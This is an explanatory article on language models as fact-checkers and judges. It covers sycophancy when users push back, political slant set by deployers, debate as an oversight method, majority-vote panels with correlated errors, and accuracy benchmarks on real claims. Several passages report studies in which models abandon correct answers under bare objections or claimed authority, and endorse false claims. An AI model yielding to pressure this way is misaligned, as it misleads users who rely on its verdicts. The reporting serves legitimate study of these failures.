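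In its explanation, DeepSeek objected that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, which suggests that it judged whether the statement suited its author rather than whether it was right. Germani and Spitale think that the models learned such expectations from text, or that post-training taught them to be cautious about official positions, but the experiment can't distinguish these causes. The experiment was also much better at detecting labels that lower agreement than labels that raise it, because most ratings were already close to 100 percent.

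Models usually agreed slightly less with a political statement when told that they had written it themselves, whereas Chae and colleagues found that the same label raised scores when models rated quality. Because the tasks differ, neither result is a safe guide to the other task.

Leaving out the author's identity removes the effect of the label. If the author might matter, the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking twice, once with the source and once without. It also suggests checking with a second model, but all four models in the experiment shifted in the same direction when given the Chinese label, so a second model could easily repeat the first one's mistake. A model's written reasons are not a dependable check either, since they often omit a cue that changed the answer.

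### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is moving towards the user's opinion without new evidence or argument. Post-training can produce it without anybody intending to. A common method trains a reward model on pairs of responses, so that the difference between their scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, predicts which one a rater will prefer:

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

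Suppose two responses are equally good but only one agrees with the rater, and raters choose that one 60 percent of the time. The agreeing response then scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of one response over another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the responses' scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to agree or disagree before, the odds of agreeing become about 58 to 1. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and developers can reward disagreement when the user is wrong. But the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

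### When the user keeps objecting

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how language models handle climate questions. The best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style questions correctly. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence.

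All 15 models gave way, and their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, according to Das in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model ended up confirming false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. But Global Issues attributes such endorsements to only some of the models. A model can abandon a right answer without endorsing the user's false one, for example by saying that scientists are divided.

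About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, a remark like "I don't think that's right." If about a third of the right answers eventually changed, that first remark overturned roughly a quarter of all the right answers.

A University of Arizona team tested seven older models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The University of Arizona's *Study* summarises the results, which appeared in the journal Scientific Reports. When a user repeated false statements during a long conversation, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable to this pressure on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so their verdict depended on when the user stopped asking.

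DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model when the prompts became more argumentative, but that ranking is doubtful because it was mostly due to sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably. In separate tests on films and novels, a researcher writing for Stuff (2026) found Claude the most resistant to falsehoods, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

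Claimed authority seems especially effective at changing a model's answer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reviews a test in which a confident user urged a wrong reading of a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a right answer in 46 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59 percent, and a user who posed as a senior physician had the most success. Users can also sway a model without arguing. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients mentioned a wrong self-diagnosis, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo lost 39. The patient's diagnosis accounted for 81 percent of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's errors, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. These models are old, so their figures should not be read as rates for late 2026.

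A fresh conversation removes the earlier messages from the model's input, so the model should regain the accuracy it has without pressure, which was 31 to 35 points higher in the UNESCO tests. This is an inference from how the models work, not a measured effect. The inference fails if the chatbot stores the user's opinions between conversations or if the user states them again in the new question.

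### Telling pressure from argument

A model acting as a judge should no more ignore every objection than yield to every one, because even bare disagreement can be weak evidence. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in its answer, and users object to 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. An objection is then four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or from 90 percent to 69 percent. The model should become less confident and perhaps check its work, but it should still give the same verdict. Repeating the objection adds almost nothing, because the same person is likely to object again whether the answer is right or wrong.

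By this standard, the first stage of the UNESCO tests identifies sycophancy fairly well, because the user offered no reason and the facts were well established. Later stages are harder to interpret. A real expert's view deserves some weight, and a real study might justify a new verdict, so a model that accepts fabricated evidence it can't check may be gullible without being sycophantic. As reported, the tests also challenged only right answers, so a model that ignored every objection would have had a perfect score.

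The Arizona team gave models a chance to correct their mistakes, and four of the seven corrected all of them on a second attempt. A model that reversed every answer on request would do equally well, so this result alone doesn't show good judgement. To distinguish judgement from compliance, researchers would have to challenge both right and wrong answers, sometimes with a bare objection and sometimes with a sound argument. A good judge would change its wrong answers when given sound arguments and keep its right answers when given bare objections. The same distinction matters in structured debates, where other models make the arguments.

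Users can avoid some of the pressure by not revealing which side they are on. If the resident wants to contest a verdict, a specific reason, such as the date the bypass opened, gives the model something to assess, whereas "Are you sure?" only hints at which answer the resident would like.

### Who configures the judge

Whoever deploys a model can bias its verdicts before any user types a question, through settings that users normally don't see. They can use the system prompt to tell the model to take a political view or play a character, and they can limit its search tool to chosen websites.

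Elon Musk's company xAI has explicitly configured its chatbot Grok to be "not woke". Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok's third version promoted fringe views on climate that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked why, Grok replied that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral". That explanation is plausible, but Grok's own account doesn't prove how xAI configured it. A verdict can also vary with the user's apparent beliefs. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* describes tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Grok gave climate denial content to a user who seemed to be anti-science, and ChatGPT's answers also varied with the user's persona.

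In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested the effects of deliberate political slant in two experiments with 705 American adults. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and searched left-leaning news sites, and the other was set up the same way with right-leaning principles and sites. Both had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite independent fact-checkers where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment they used each chatbot for four headlines, and in the second they chose one chatbot.

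Despite the tilt, both chatbots were mostly right. The left-leaning one labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. On false headlines, the ranges were 90 to 91 percent and 85 to 91 percent. A determined deployer could probably make a chatbot less accurate than this, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots had instructions to consult such sites. He and colleagues also changed the instructions and the news sources together and had no untilted chatbot for comparison, so the experiments can't show how much either change reduced accuracy.

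The table shows how the chatbots' verdicts changed participants' average trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced participants' trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. The chatbot's politics made little difference to these effects. Participants trusted correctly labelled true headlines somewhat less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own views, but the researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. Most participants recognised which way each chatbot leaned, but this gave them little protection against its mistakes.

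Given a choice, 89 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives picked the chatbot that shared their political leaning. A deployer could also tell a model to argue for something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it.

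## Debates and panels of several models

A person who doubts one model's verdict can bring in other models. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a third model. This should give the judge better arguments. In a panel, several models answer the question separately and the majority verdict wins, which should cancel out individual mistakes.

### Why a lie should be easier to expose than to defend

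*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. One model wins only if the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

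"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, which is much easier than comparing every possible holiday.

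A short debate can settle a question that the judge could not work through alone. Suppose a model claims that 1,024 accident records contain 90 deaths, when the true number is 80. It has to give a subtotal for each half of the records, and if the subtotals add up to 90, at least one is wrong. Its opponent picks a wrong half, and the first model has to split that half too. After ten rounds only one record is left, and the judge can read it. If the original total was right, the first model can give correct subtotals in every round, and its opponent has no error to point out. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

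The method fails if the judge can't check the last step. Irving and colleagues point out that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin. Likewise, nobody in the speed-limit dispute can show what would have happened under the old limit. The original theory also assumed that the honest debater had unrealistic computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest model can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more.

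### People judging COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Participants judged a claim, followed three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then judged it again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In another 448, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for a randomly chosen side.

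| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' advantage was not statistically significant. The advantages differ because debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

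The adviser was also wrong in about half the sessions, which makes it a weak baseline for debate. The session counts imply that judges ended up right about 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do as well with one that was right 70 percent of the time as they did with debate.

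Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with language models. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 69.8 percent of debates, about as often as people did. When the researchers told it to play participants with particular ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 78.5 percent if the debaters were told whom it was playing and 77.3 percent if they weren't. The experiment doesn't show why playing a person helped. GPT-4o's training data may also have included discussion of these claims, which would make the task easier than judging a new dispute.

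### Later tests of debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar experiment on little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). This supports the earlier result, but the debate group started 10 points lower than the adviser group and finished only about nine points higher. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

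Debate helped models less than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but had no significant effect on four other commercial models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85 to 79 percent. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to about 48 percent. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has less to gain from a debate, which gives the false answer as much space as the true one.

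In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

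Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a judge can check an objection to a computer program more easily than one about why road deaths fell. Still, a user can try this with little effort by asking a second model for the most serious error in the first model's verdict and then checking that objection.

People can also fall for a debater's rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, professional jargon, a logical fallacy, or early information meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person.

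The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the same devices might have less effect in an unselected debate. Only one side used a device in each debate, and if both had, the effects might have partly cancelled out. But the result shows that having an opponent does not remove the advantage of a persuasive style.

### The jury theorem

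The case for voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns majority votes on questions with two possible answers and assumes that the judges are competent and independent. If $n$ judges, an odd number, are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

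$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five judges are each independently right 70 percent of the time, the probability that exactly three are right is $10\times0.7^3\times0.3^2$, or 30.9 percent. The probability is 36.0 percent for exactly four and 16.8 percent for all five, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With nine such judges, the figure rises to 90 percent. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right just 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

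The improvement also depends on the judges making different mistakes. If the five judges who are each right 70 percent of the time always err together, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time. If they act as one judge in 39 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time ($0.39\times70+0.61\times84$).

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. For example, giving every judge the same expert report may make each more accurate, but if the report is wrong, they will probably all make the same mistake.

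### Asking one model many times

Sampling one model repeatedly averages out the randomness in token sampling, but every answer comes from the same parameters, unlike the answers from a panel of different models. If the model clearly favours "True", that will almost always be the most common of 50 answers, whether or not the claim is true.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 such answers, sampling each question 50 times per run. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, and was wrong in 36 percent of its high-agreement cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so current models may have different error rates. Repeated sampling can still improve accuracy when a model makes only occasional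 mistakes, and an even split between verdicts is a useful sign that its answer is unstable.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A panel of different models reduces this dependence much less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark two models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

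Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

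Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote, but the actual panel reached 72 percent. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

The table compares each panel's majority vote with its best member. It includes *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) and *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models judge whether answers were correct.

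| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, the same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel of three | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |

These comparisons favour the single model because researchers can identify the best one only after marking the answers. On Kohli's first task, the nine models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, so voting would have been about 4.5 points more accurate than picking one at random. A user who already knows which model is best for a subject has less reason to ask a panel.

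For 98.4 percent of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but majority voting often failed to select it. When every model is wrong, choosing between their answers cannot help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

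Choosing models from different developers reduces the overlap somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those errors. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1 percent. Gorbett and colleagues, who read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With those correlations, both models would accept 4.2 percent and 3.3 percent of false claims, respectively. In their data, pairing different families reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from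 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly.

Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is larger than 72, both are wrong about the same statement. This check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

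Letting the judges talk to each other can make them less independent. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a true background belief and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in panels of three copies of one model. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5 percent of those in the majority. The panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Human judges did well by voting without discussion, and discussion did not improve their results. A user who consults several chatbots should therefore collect all their verdicts before showing any of them another's answer.

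### Five models and a thousand claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) measured how often leading models disagree about claims that people want to check. Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, a fact-checking company that has an interest in showing that a single chatbot's verdict is not enough, and the other two are students. In the August 2026 study, five models with web search (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research) judged 1,000 recent claims from Lenz's users. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts, from "True" to "False", and could not abstain.

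The researchers obtained five usable verdicts on each of 997 claims. The models disagreed on 63 percent of these claims, but this counts cases where one model answered "True" and another "Mostly True."

| Furthest-apart verdicts | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| The same | All "True" | 37% |
| One step apart | "True" and "Mostly True" | 40% |
| Two steps apart | "True" and "Mixed" | 12% |
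| Three steps apart | "True" and "Mostly False" | 8% |
| Four steps apart | "True" and "False" | 3% |

Verdicts were at least two steps apart on 23 percent of claims, which is a better measure of serious disagreement. This share was highest for health claims, at 30 percent, and lowest for history, at 13 percent. Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that would also appear if one model answered five times. The researchers substituted Claude Opus 4.8 for Fable 5 on 145 claims where Fable 5 gave no usable answer.

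The study has no answer key, so it can't show which model was right. That would require comparing the models' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. But if each claim has exactly one correct label, the models' disagreement sets a minimum error rate. Even if the most common verdict was always correct, about 23 percent of the individual verdicts were wrong, though often by only one step.

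Unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. Five models could all give the same wrong verdict if they found the same mistaken news report. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed.

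## Accuracy on real factual disputes

The five models that judged claims from Lenz's users often contradicted one another, but without an answer key nobody could tell which was right. Researchers have scored chatbots on questions that people really argue about, using verdicts published by professional fact-checkers and rules published by election officials as answer keys.

### Claims that PolitiFact had already rated

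PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims as "True", "Mostly true", "Half true", "Mostly false", "False" or "Pants on fire", the last being for false claims that are also ridiculous. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues had 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek predict PolitiFact's label for 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. The newest model dates from March 2025.

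In the basic test, a model saw only the claim and who had made it. One claim, posted on Facebook, was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's land. The table shows how often a model's label exactly matched PolitiFact's. Models could also answer "Not enough information", which never counted as a match.

| Model | Alone | With its own web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
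|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |

A program that always answered "False" would have scored 31 percent, because PolitiFact gave that label to 1,931 of the claims. GPT-4o on its own scored lower. Reasoning models did only a little better on average, though o1 was 15 points more accurate than GPT-4o.

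Search helped the OpenAI models a great deal, partly because the answers were already online. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46 percent of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers with search switched on, so it may rarely have used search results.

For the curated evidence, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, then gave each model the six summaries most similar to the claim. Accuracy rose to 84 percent or more for every model in the table, and they conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the six for 98 percent of claims. A model could therefore do well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. The experiment shows that models can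 use a published verdict, but it is weak evidence that they could reach the same verdict from the underlying facts.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that accuracy improved by 233 percent on average. This figure is the relative rise in a different measure, called macro F1. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's, and recall $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model finds. The two combine into

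$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.90 with the summaries, an increase of more than 240 percent, while its accuracy rose by 59 percentage points.

The search models also tended to cite sources with left-leaning audiences, even when the researchers left out PolitiFact. Still, nearly 99 percent of the cited sources had a good reliability rating. The researchers could not tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the range of reliable sources online.

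### Why six labels are harder than two

Random guessing is right half the time with two labels and one time in six with six labels. The boundaries between neighbouring labels also depend on judgement. Suppose a councillor says that road deaths fell by a third after the new speed limit. Deaths did fall from 12 to 8, but the councillor does not mention that a bypass opened in the same year. In the researchers' instructions, a "Mostly true" claim "needs clarification or additional information", and a "Half true" claim "leaves out important details". Two careful fact-checkers with the same evidence could easily disagree about which label fits.

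An earlier experiment, which DeVerna and colleagues cite, shows how much accuracy depends on the rating scale. Hoes and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 judged nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims correctly when they reduced the labels to true and false. On the six-point scale, it judged between 10 and 47 percent correctly, depending on the label.

Counting only exact matches also treats small and large mistakes alike. Even with both search and the summaries, GPT-4o identified only 64 percent of the "Pants on fire" claims, and it seems to have labelled most of the rest "False". Someone deciding whether to believe the story about Bill Gates's potatoes would be badly misled by the label "True" but not by "False", yet both errors lower the model's score equally.

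### Before anyone has published the answer

PolitiFact had already published its verdict on every claim in that study. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their own article on it, and asked again afterwards.

In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One entry can cover several models. Most of the errors concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for footage of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed that fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street, a date in October 2024 and an Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first.

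Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, and ChatGPT in nine. These counts are not error rates, because Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked in total.

The charity's articles often helped the models correct their errors. After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer, and some corrections on other topics cited the articles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

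OpenAI objected that the testers used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that cannot open a link can only guess what the picture shows, so some of these errors may not occur when a user uploads the picture. The model should still have said that it could not see the picture. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and added that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were probably already online, so the check does not show what the website would have answered on the first day.

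### Rules that have changed

Text can mislead a chatbot too, especially when a once-correct answer has expired. For its first benchmark report, published in autumn 2026, the charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the five criteria for marking the answers:

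- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, meaning current information
- consistency over time and across rewordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, and several stated a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Asking daily for ten weeks gives about 1,540 answers per model, which is plenty for measuring consistency, but they cover only 22 questions.

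*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found similar faults in answers about American elections. It was published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. The researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and put them to six chatbots in English and Spanish in June 2026, collecting 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were questions ordinary voters might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail. Seven analysts marked the chatbots' answers against correct answers the researchers had compiled from official sources.

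| Chatbot | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | about 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Another 16 percent of the English answers got the main point right but were not counted as complete because they omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline. The remaining 12 percent or so were outdated or plainly wrong. In Spanish, 18 percent were outdated or plainly wrong, but most of the gap in complete answers between the two languages came from omissions.

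Some of the errors could cause a person to lose their vote. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. In Arizona, voters whose signature did not match the one on file had five calendar days after the election to fix the mismatch. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days, which was an older rule.

The models also did better when a question named the specific point at issue. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their postal ballot, but if the digits are missing, officials can verify the ballot by checking the signature. When asked directly about the digits, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in only nine of 36 answers and explained the fallback in four of those. A user who does not know to ask about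 a rule is therefore less likely to learn about its exceptions.

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, so part of the difference between models could be chance. They also chose states with recent legal changes or past controversies, where errors are more likely. They queried five of the chatbots through developer interfaces but Muse Spark by hand, which makes its scores less comparable with the others.

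### Falsehoods that have already been debunked

The other five questions for each state contained a false or misleading claim, for example about tampered voting machines or votes by non-citizens. The chatbots rejected the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1 to 2 percent. Most of the remaining answers were evasive.

The models did best on specific stories about past election fraud, which news media and fact-checkers had covered at length. They did worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to reject a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's postal votes) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore regard these results as a best case.

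In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how AI chatbots handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated fewer uncritically than search engines did (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did worse.

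Every claim in these two tests was false or misleading, so the tests did not measure how often the chatbots would reject a true one.

### Grok's verdicts on X

Users of the social network X often ask Grok for a verdict publicly by tagging it in a reply to a post. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 requests made this way from March to May 2025. About 18 percent were to verify something ("Is this true?"), and another 12.5 percent were about debates ("Who is right?").

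*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a sample of verification requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified Grok's answers, and two people checked 100 of them. For answers that both they and the model classified as clear verdicts, their classifications almost always matched.

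About 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred to reports or searches too vaguely for readers to check, and the rest offered no evidence.

The near-even split between true and false does not measure Grok's accuracy, so the researchers gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. When Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. This agreement is only modest evidence of accuracy, because two chatbots can make the same mistake.

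### How often fact-checkers agree with one another

Comparing Grok with human fact-checkers gives a more useful measure. In a study that Wack and Warren describe, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3's verdicts matched those of a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers' verdicts matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. Bobek and colleagues cite a figure of about 54 percent for Grok from the same research team, which may come from an earlier version of the paper.

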